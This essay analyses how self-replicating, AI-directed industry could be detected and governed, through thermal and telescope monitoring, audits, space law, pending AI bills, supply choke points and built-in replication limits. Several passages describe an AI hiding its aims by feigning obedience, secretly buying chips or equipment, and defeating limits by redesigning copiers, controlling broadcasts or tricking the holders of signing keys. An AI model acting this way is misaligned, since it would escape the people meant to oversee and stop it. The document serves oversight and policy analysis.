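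A large swarm would still be hard to hide in the blind region. Matching present energy use would take 5,900 square kilometres of collectors. If they stayed together and reflected light as well as Mercury does, a small telescope could see them at twilight, but widely scattered collectors would be much fainter. A second infrared telescope in an orbit closer to the Sun would cover most of the blind region. Mainzer and colleagues considered such orbits for NEO Surveyor, but they would have made its data link far slower.

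Stone's 20% looks reasonable for the first few years, when a project is small and could pass for a mine. It would be too high for a project that already produces more energy than humanity does, unless nobody had built a telescope to observe the right place.

### Heat from very fast replicators

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the robotics researcher Freitas (2000) studied the more extreme case of microscopic machines that copy themselves by consuming living matter. He assumed that building each kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules of heat. On that assumption, machines that worked slowly enough to warm Earth by only 4 °C would take about 20 months to consume all life on it. Faster machines would produce more heat and be detectable sooner.

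Four degrees of warming would reveal the machines very late, however. By Freitas's equation, that much warming requires about 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat, more than 500 times the power people use now. He therefore recommended constant satellite monitoring for local hot spots. Slower machines might escape thermal monitoring, but they would need many years, and he expected people to find them by sampling soil, water and air.

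Hal Finney, in the reply *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that widely scattered machines might produce no obvious hot spots. If they copied themselves every 100 seconds and did not slow down to avoid overheating, temperatures would go from noticeably warmer to hot enough to kill everything in only six or seven doublings, or about 10 to 12 minutes.

One of Freitas's own cases has a similar problem. He imagined airborne machines that use sunlight and carbon dioxide to copy themselves in about 46 minutes. Instruments could detect the machines once they blocked 1% of sunlight, but 3.5 hours later the machines would block nearly all of it. Dust monitors a million times more sensitive would add only about 10.5 hours of warning, because each doubling of sensitivity gains one doubling time.

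Nobody has built machines like these. If ordinary factories doubled every year, the same million-fold improvement in sensitivity would give about 20 years' more warning. Sensitive instruments are therefore much more useful against industry growing at the speeds Binder calculated than against microscopic replicators. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), thought effective defences against replicators were feasible but would take significant effort to develop.

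### Traces on asteroids and the Moon

Telescopes might miss a small factory that a spacecraft could find up close. Ellery lists what self-replicating probes from another civilisation might have left behind, and the list applies equally to machines from Earth.

Asteroid mines would leave little evidence. An efficient replicator would recycle its chemicals and reuse old machines. Processing the rock could produce clays that also form naturally, so a mined asteroid would be hard to tell from an untouched one in infrared. Many asteroids are already loose piles of rubble, which would disguise digging. Discarded machines or porcelain insulators would be clear evidence of mining.

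The Moon would preserve more. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed its surface in enough detail to show objects about half a metre across. In these pictures, software trained to detect unusual features has found Apollo landing sites and the crash site of the Ranger 6 probe. But a different method, which looks for shapes unlike natural ones, marked parts of Mars as possibly artificial. Ellery thinks existing maps rule out old artefacts on the Moon's surface but not buried ones.

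If lunar factories used thorium reactors, they would also change the proportions of certain atoms in the soil. Ellery suggests looking for this change by comparing thorium-232 with neodymium-144 or barium-137. Scientists discovered a natural reactor at Oklo in Gabon in a similar way, well over a billion years after it stopped running, because its uranium contained too little uranium-235. The method would need very sensitive instruments on the Moon, and could detect a reactor only after the reactor had run long enough to leave waste.

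Heat would reveal a working reactor sooner. At night, a square of lunar ground 300 metres across gives off about half a megawatt of heat. A two-megawatt factory module there would give off at least four times as much. Metzger's first set would add only about an eighth to the ground's output, which could easily be mistaken from orbit for boulders still warm from the day.

### Telling who directs an industry

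None of this would show who makes the decisions. A factory gives off the same heat whether its manager is a person or an AI model, and a company looks the same from outside whether or not its directors check an AI system's advice before following it. An observer could also mistake an ordinary automated mine for a rogue system.

Better evidence comes from inside the organisation. Auditors could check who approves purchases and new sites, who can change the AI's instructions, and whether anyone has recently overruled it. They could also ask the people officially in charge to halt production without warning, then check whether the site's power use falls. A refusal by the AI would be much more informative than obedience, which would be only moderate evidence of human control, since a system hiding its aims might obey while it still needed people.

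Attempts by AI systems to gain independence are another sign. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that a model trying to take over the world in the near future would take steps towards greater self-sufficiency that people could watch for. Such steps might include secretly buying chips, paying people to maintain hidden equipment, or setting up a company that builds robots. Banks, chip sellers and cloud providers might notice these steps.

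### A watch-list

How much warning a sign gives depends on how large the industry already is and how quickly it grows. Let one complete set of plants contain everything an industry needs to copy itself, including chip plants, power stations and robot factories. Suppose people could no longer stop the industry once it had 64 such sets at separate sites. If it has n sets now, doubles every d years, and observers take D years to collect and confirm the evidence, the warning time is

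W = d × log₂(64/n) − D.

The table assumes that D is one year, roughly what to expect from annual statistics.

| Stage | Signs | Complete sets | Warning if it doubles every year | Warning if it doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Robots do most of the assembly and repair in a robot factory, and total human hours fall while output rises. A chip plant keeps up its output as its specialists leave | None | More than 5 years | More than 29 years |
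| Middle | One complete set runs for months without staff, remote operators or deliveries | 1 | 5 years | 29 years |
| Middle | Most of the industry's output goes into building more plants, and its sites supply one another with chips and tools | 8 | 2 years | 14 years |
| Late | New chip plants appear in satellite images faster than inspectors can visit them | 32 | None | 4 years |

The early signs give more warning than the formula shows, because the industry still has to complete its first set. That could take months or decades, and the doubling time doesn't help predict how long. Early signs will often have innocent explanations, so they would justify inspections but hardly an attack.

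In space, one complete set might be enough to cross the threshold if nobody could reach it. The middle signs would then come too late, so people would have to act on earlier ones, such as chipmaking tools in a lunar cargo or a lunar factory that built a second set of machines and imported only the electronics.

Faster reporting would help most if growth were fast. If observers could confirm the evidence in one month instead of a year, then at a one-year doubling time the late sign would give 11 months' warning instead of none. At a five-year doubling time, the same improvement would extend the warning only from four years to nearly five.

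## Choosing rules and limits

Noticing an AI-directed industry early helps only if somebody has the legal power to inspect, restrict or close it. On Earth, the country where a factory stands already has that power. No country owns territory in space, so the law there works through the companies that launch machines and the governments that license those companies.

### What space law requires

More than 100 countries, including all those with heavy rockets, belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Four of its articles bear on industry beyond Earth:

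- Article II bars countries from claiming any part of space, the Moon or another celestial body as territory, whether by occupying it or by using it.
- Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them.
- Article VIII gives the country that registers a spacecraft jurisdiction and control over it, both in space and on another body.
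- Article IX requires countries to have "due regard" for one another's interests and to avoid harmful contamination. They must also consult others before any activity that they think could cause harmful interference.

Countries disagree about whether Article II of the Outer Space Treaty allows mining. A 2015 US law lets companies own what they extract, and its supporters compare them to fishing crews, who own their catch but not the sea. Critics reply that a mine that keeps others out for decades amounts to a territorial claim. A self-replicating factory would strengthen the critics' case because it would keep spreading over new ground.

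Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty is a weak restraint because it requires countries only to consult. If one country's solar collectors were about to shade another's, the second could ask for talks, but the first could keep building afterwards. Any country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

Articles VI and VIII matter more in practice, because they let a government attach conditions to a licence before launch. It could require a company to report what its satellites carry, keep a working command link, admit inspectors to its control rooms and retire each satellite by a fixed date. Regulators already punish owners for what their satellites do. In 2023 the FCC fined the television company Dish $150,000 for retiring a satellite in a lower orbit than it had promised. A fine of that size would do little to deter a company planning a million satellites.

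International radio regulations already require something close to an off switch: every satellite must be able to stop transmitting on command. The regulations do not cover lasers, which SpaceX's planned data centre satellites would use for almost all their communication. A licence could extend the requirement to laser links and to the AI chips. The switch would be hardest to defeat if it had its own receiver, wired directly to the power supply, so that software on the satellite could not override it.

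No US agency had clear authority over what a company did with a factory after landing it on the Moon when, in August 2025, the president ordered the Commerce Department to draft a process for new kinds of space activity. The Federal Aviation Administration reviews cargo before launch, the FCC licenses radio, and another agency licenses cameras that photograph Earth.

### The supposed legal vacuum

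*Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a JURIST commentary by Vishal Sharma, argues that AI in orbit escapes the law because no regulator can board a satellite to audit it and no court can seize one. Sharma expects technology companies to end up beyond the reach of governments' "kill-switches".

The same commentary accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction and control over SpaceX's satellites, which defeats most of the claim as it applies to the United States. Even on the ground, courts rarely seize servers and instead order the owner to act. SpaceX's executives, bank accounts, launch sites and control rooms are all on Earth. A company that refused to switch off its satellites could lose its permission to launch replacements.

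Sharma's argument is stronger for countries other than the United States. If an American satellite leaked Indian citizens' data, India would have no jurisdiction over the satellite, and the treaty would not oblige the United States to enforce Indian privacy law. India could fine SpaceX's local business or bar it from serving Indian customers, but it could not order a shutdown. A country that feared an AI system on American satellites would therefore have to persuade the US government to act.

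Companies might also register their satellites in a lenient country, as shipowners do. But international law makes the country that hosts a launch liable for damage too, even if the satellite belongs to someone else. That gives the few countries with heavy rockets a reason to check foreign cargo. A company also cannot opt out of a treaty through an agreement with its customers, such as Starlink's terms of service, which call Mars a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority.

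The Outer Space Treaty is much less suited to machines built beyond Earth than to machines launched from it. Article VIII gives a country jurisdiction over objects "launched into outer space". It protects the ownership of things built on another body but does not clearly extend jurisdiction to them. If a 10-tonne seed doubled ten times using only lunar material, it would become an industry of 10,240 tonnes, 99.9% of which had never been launched. Under Article VI, the government that licensed the seed would still be responsible for what its company did. If an AI system had taken over from the company, other countries could complain to that government, but the government might have no one to give orders to. A licence could reduce the legal uncertainty by requiring the company to register every new machine as if it had been launched.

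Sharma proposes applying rules according to what a system does, wherever it is, and building monitoring programs into satellite hardware to prove compliance continuously. These programs would help a government supervise satellites it cannot visit, provided the AI could not alter the programs.

### What AI law covers

The preamble to the European Union's AI Act already lists the risk of models making copies of themselves, along with the ability to control physical systems. Under the EU's code of practice, both are among the capabilities that developers of general-purpose models should consider when assessing large-scale risks. In California's law on frontier models, SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk includes the related danger of a model evading its developer's control.

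These rules apply to model developers. Applying them there works well for software replication, which developers can test for before release, but less well for industry. One company might use a model to run a mine, another to run a robot factory and a third to run a chip plant. Each use could look harmless, and an assessment of the model alone could easily miss that the three together were approaching closure.

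Several bills in the US Congress would go further. One of them, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the plan would have to analyse the models' "self-replication capabilities". The copy of the bill on Congress.wiki also calls for ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, up to possible nationalisation. The self-replication clause would produce evidence about replication but set no limit on it.

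The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that it considered too dangerous, and would require the companies to build the means to do so, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Such an order could stop a factory whose AI ran in its developer's data centre, but would do little about a freely available model running on the factory's own computers.

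Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest of these bills in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", which might well cover an AI that could build an industry beyond people's reach. The summary's examples of dangerous capabilities are subverting shutdown commands and making unauthorised cyberattacks, and it does not mention self-replication or factories.

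Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The bill would ban any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research and to hack into computers. Its sponsors have said that today's models can do both.

A ban on the precursors of self-replicating industry would run into the same problem, because most modern factories already use robots and some help make more robots. Arms control agreements often avoid this problem by setting numerical limits. An international agreement on missile exports, for instance, sets its strictest limits on rockets that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. A comparable rule for industry might apply to any group of sites that ran for more than 30 days without staff and made over half of their own replacement equipment by value.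 Companies would try to stay just below the limits, so regulators would have to revise them, but everyone would know which factories the rule covered.

None of these bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Reason reports that Casar now wants a narrower ban on AI that designs better AI. Such a ban could delay the threshold by slowing research, but it would not restrict what existing models could build.

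### Where to intervene

A rule is easiest to enforce where an industry depends on a few suppliers.

| Place to intervene | Who controls it | What a rule would cost | How builders could avoid it | How those in control could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | One maker of the best lithography machines and a few chipmakers | Less AI for everyone, including doctors and scientists | Hidden stocks, smuggling, older chips | By starving rivals of computing power |
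| Heavy launch | SpaceX, a few other companies and the Chinese state | Inspections and delays for ordinary missions | False cargo lists, or staying on Earth | By keeping competitors out of space |
| Robot factories | Hundreds of companies | Dearer goods, and fewer robots for care and dangerous work | Specialised machines instead of humanoids | By protecting established makers |
| Power | Thousands of utilities and local authorities | Slower connections for new factories | Their own solar panels or gas turbines | By favouring well-connected owners |
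| Permission to run without staff | National and local governments | Wages and some lost output | Token staff who approve whatever the AI proposes | By selling exemptions |

Chips are the strongest of these control points. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on them in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that all the important chip companies are in those two countries or in states that depend on them. The two governments would tell the companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could use sales records to trace many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

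The missing 1.5% is significant because it amounts to 150,000 of every 10 million chips, about nine times as many as in the Meta cluster whose failures Forethought used to estimate how long chips would last in orbit. But hidden chips wear out, and nobody could openly replace them, so controlling new production matters more than finding every old chip.

Calling the other chipmaking countries dependent is also too simple. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, the Netherlands took almost a year to introduce its own limits. A rule on advanced chips would also restrict the AI more than the machines it directs, because those machines can use older chips, which many more plants make.

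Launch is nearly as concentrated. A commenter on the *Space governance problem profile* argues that US policy is a more practical target than broad international agreements. SpaceX's dominance supports this, because a single government licenses most of the world's launch capacity. Checking cargo is harder than licensing rockets. An Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019 had launched from Florida carrying thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals that an American foundation had added without telling the lander's operator. A lithography machine would be harder to hide, but the case shows that reviewers depend on what companies tell them. Launch controls also stop being effective once a seed has landed and can make what it needs, and they don't affect industry that stays on Earth.

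Robot factories are a poor place to intervene because there are so many. In November 2025, China's planning agency counted more than 150 companies making humanoids in China. Some robot parts come from far fewer places. China makes about nine-tenths of the strongest magnets, which robots' motors need. After it began requiring export licences for some of these magnets in April 2025, Musk said the change had delayed Tesla's Optimus robot. Magnets could therefore be an effective control point, though China restricted them in a trade dispute and not for safety.

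Electricity is also hard to control centrally. A utility can refuse to connect a suspicious site, but the site's operators can buy solar panels, which are cheap and have many legitimate uses. The most useful rule on electricity might be a requirement to report large private supplies, so that inspectors know where to look.

A staffing rule would act directly on the labour test. American nuclear power stations must already keep licensed operators in the control room, and ships must carry a minimum crew. A similar rule could require a chip plant or robot factory to employ enough people to stop it, repair it and restart it. Their skills matter more than their number, because a crew that only approves an AI's decisions soon forgets how to make its own. A regulator could therefore require each plant to run without AI direction for one week a year. If output halved during that week, the plant would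 lose about 1% of its annual production.

The loss would be much larger if the need for human staff slowed growth all year round. The gains that Binder calculated come from removing this limit, so companies would press hard for exemptions as robots improved. A staffing rule costs little today, but it would become expensive once robots were good enough for the rule to restrict growth.

### Whether countries would keep to the rules

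Past treaties give some reason to hope that countries can agree on rules before anyone can profit from breaking them. Countries signed the Outer Space Treaty two years before the first Moon landing, and none is known to have broken its ban on stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1991 the countries that govern Antarctica banned mining there, when nobody could have done it profitably.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 shows how rules for space can fail when the main countries don't join. It would have created an international system to manage lunar resources once mining became feasible. The United States, Russia and China, the countries most likely to build on the Moon, never joined, so it does not bind them.

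Competition would also make a rule about industry harder to maintain than one about Antarctica, and Binder expects at least one country to allow automated factories. A narrower rule could still stop that country from buying advanced chips or heavy launches.

The number of suppliers makes a large difference to how long such a rule might last. Suppose it works only while every country that could supply the restricted item keeps to it, and each has a 1% chance of dropping out in any year. Three countries would all keep to it for ten years with a probability of

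0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%,

while for twenty countries the figure would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. These chances are not really independent, because one country's departure would give the others a reason to follow. The comparison still favours a narrow agreement about chips or launch over a general treaty on automated factories.

A narrow agreement gives its few members great power over everyone else. If the United States and China decided who could buy chips, they could hold back every other country's industry while building their own, or use the inspections to protect favoured companies. Poorer countries would lose most, since cheap automated production could raise their living standards enormously. Letting outsiders join the inspections would reduce this danger, as would an expiry date that forced members to renew the rules openly. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* favours making new global arrangements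 explicitly temporary to keep options open. However, a country planning to race ahead could wait for the rules to expire.

### Limits built into the machines

Engineers could also design machines that cannot multiply freely, regardless of the law. The best precedent is a set of voluntary safety guidelines for microscopic machines that might one day copy themselves. The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, began drafting them in 1999. The guidelines advise designers to make replicators depend on "vitamins" that do not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They also recommend termination dates, records of every copy, and encrypted blueprints that any copying error would make useless.

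Biologists have shown that withholding a vitamin can stop replication. In 2015, research teams led by George Church and Farren Isaacs altered *E. coli* bacteria so that they could not live without an amino acid that nature does not supply. Church's team tested about a trillion of the cells without it and found no survivors. For a factory, the obvious vitamin is the chip in each machine's controller. If people supplied 1,000 controllers, the factory could have at most 1,000 working machines, and fewer as controllers failed.

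Self-replicating machines can be designed to store no blueprint and carry out each instruction as it arrives from outside, so they stop building when the signal stops. The engineer Ralph Merkle proposed this "broadcast architecture" for microscopic replicators. It would suit a lunar factory, because the Moon is within easy radio range of Earth, but it would work very poorly for a probe to another star, where an instruction could take years to arrive.

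Ellery's proposal, described in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, works without a signal. It imitates telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which get shorter as cells divide. Each machine stores its instructions in a row of magnetic memory cells that begins with several blank ones. The copier is built to skip the first cell, so every new machine has one fewer blank cell than its parent. When the blank cells run out, the next copy loses part of the instructions.

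The length of the tail limits the number of generations, but the number of machines also depends on how many copies each one makes. If every machine makes c copies and the tail allows n generations, the total is

1 + c + c² + … + cⁿ.

With a tail of ten cells, the total is 2,047 machines if each makes two copies, but about 11 billion if each makes ten. A useful cap would therefore have to limit both the length of the tail and the number of copies each machine makes. Ellery doubts that runaway replication is realistic, because growth stops when resources run out, and proposes the cap partly to show the public that engineers take the fear seriously.

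All these measures work best against accidents. The bacteria could escape only through random mutations, and a copying error is very unlikely to lengthen a tail of blank cells in every later generation. But an AI system that can redesign the machine could deliberately add a thousand blank cells, or build a copier that doesn't skip one. If the factory depends on broadcast instructions, the AI may be the one sending them, or it could give the machines enough memory to store them. It could also look for a way to make the vitamin or do without it.

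Digital signatures would make redesign harder. The machines' controllers would run only programs signed with a secret key kept by people on Earth. An AI system without the key could design a better copier but could not get the existing machines to build one, unless it found a flaw in the controllers or tricked the people holding the key. The protection would end once the factory made its own controllers, because it could build them without the signature check. In Metzger's lunar plan, the industry starts making its own chips in the fifth generation.

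While a factory still depends on parts from Earth, built-in limits could prevent accidental growth and give people time to react, with few drawbacks. The limits become less effective as an industry makes more of its own parts, and they cannot hold back one that makes everything it needs under the direction of a capable AI pursuing growth.

### Plans for the whole Solar System and beyond

Some legal scholars think that Earth's national laws and treaties don't match the scale of activities on several worlds. They propose new institutions that would manage risks involving more than one planet or moon, such as contamination and asteroid impacts, and revise the rules as evidence comes in. Such an institution could keep a register of self-replicating machines and set common standards for licensing them. It would have to rely on governments to enforce its decisions, at least until it had its own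 ships, which would again raise the problem of concentrated power.

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes dividing space in advance to remove the motive for a race. People would receive claims to resources beyond Earth, which they could later trade. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* gives the project's reasoning: if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the critical years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

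The essay objects that tradable claims would create a permanent underclass. Its writer compares them to the vouchers that gave ordinary Russians shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people sold cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. The writer would forbid people to sell their shares, or leave most of space unallocated so that later generations could correct mistakes. The AI Futures Project has considered a similar plan that would release 10% of resources immediately, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium, leaving 70% open to later decisions.

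Staged release seems the better safeguard, because it doesn't require today's governments to get a permanent division right. Others object that a permanent division might give a dictatorship a fixed share of the universe forever. Staging would help with that only if somebody could still refuse the dictatorship its later shares. Any such division is of little use unless someone can enforce it against a self-sufficient industry that takes more than its share.

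Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to enforce rules in other star systems, where police from elsewhere could not arrive in time. Every probe that left the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI supervisor. The supervisor would stay more powerful than anyone else in the settlement the probe founded, and would stop new probes from leaving without a copy of itself. It would enforce a few rules against seizing others' resources, creating suffering on a vast scale, or doing anything that could destroy the universe, if physics allows that. Otherwise the settlers would govern themselves.

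Forethought argues that someone has to prevent these harms because punishment would come too late. News of an attack on another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. With billions of galaxies, each full of settlements that slowly drift from their founders' values, even a very rare disaster would eventually happen somewhere.

The supervisor would also make some present mistakes permanent. If its rules were too broad or too hard to change, they could block moral progress for as long as it lasted, but if they were too easy to change, someone could rewrite them or forge an update. The supervisor would have to watch every large factory in its star system, which many people would consider an intolerable loss of privacy and self-government. Forethought suggests that supervisors could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect one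 another.

A shared flaw is the other great danger, and using several designs only partly solves it. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them have a flawed supervisor. With 50 independent designs, a flaw in all of them is practically impossible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

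Variety is therefore safer if a failure harms only the settlements where it happens, and more dangerous if a single failure could destroy everyone.

Such a supervisor would itself be a self-sufficient AI beyond human reach. Launching one would mean deliberately crossing the threshold in the belief that its designers had got its aims right. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can build a perfectly reliable system today, and would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the supervisor would enforce only its short list. It suggests delaying interstellar probes until people have had time to settle the design and the rules. During that delay, somebody would have to be able to stop every launch out of the Solar System, including launches by any industry already beyond human control.
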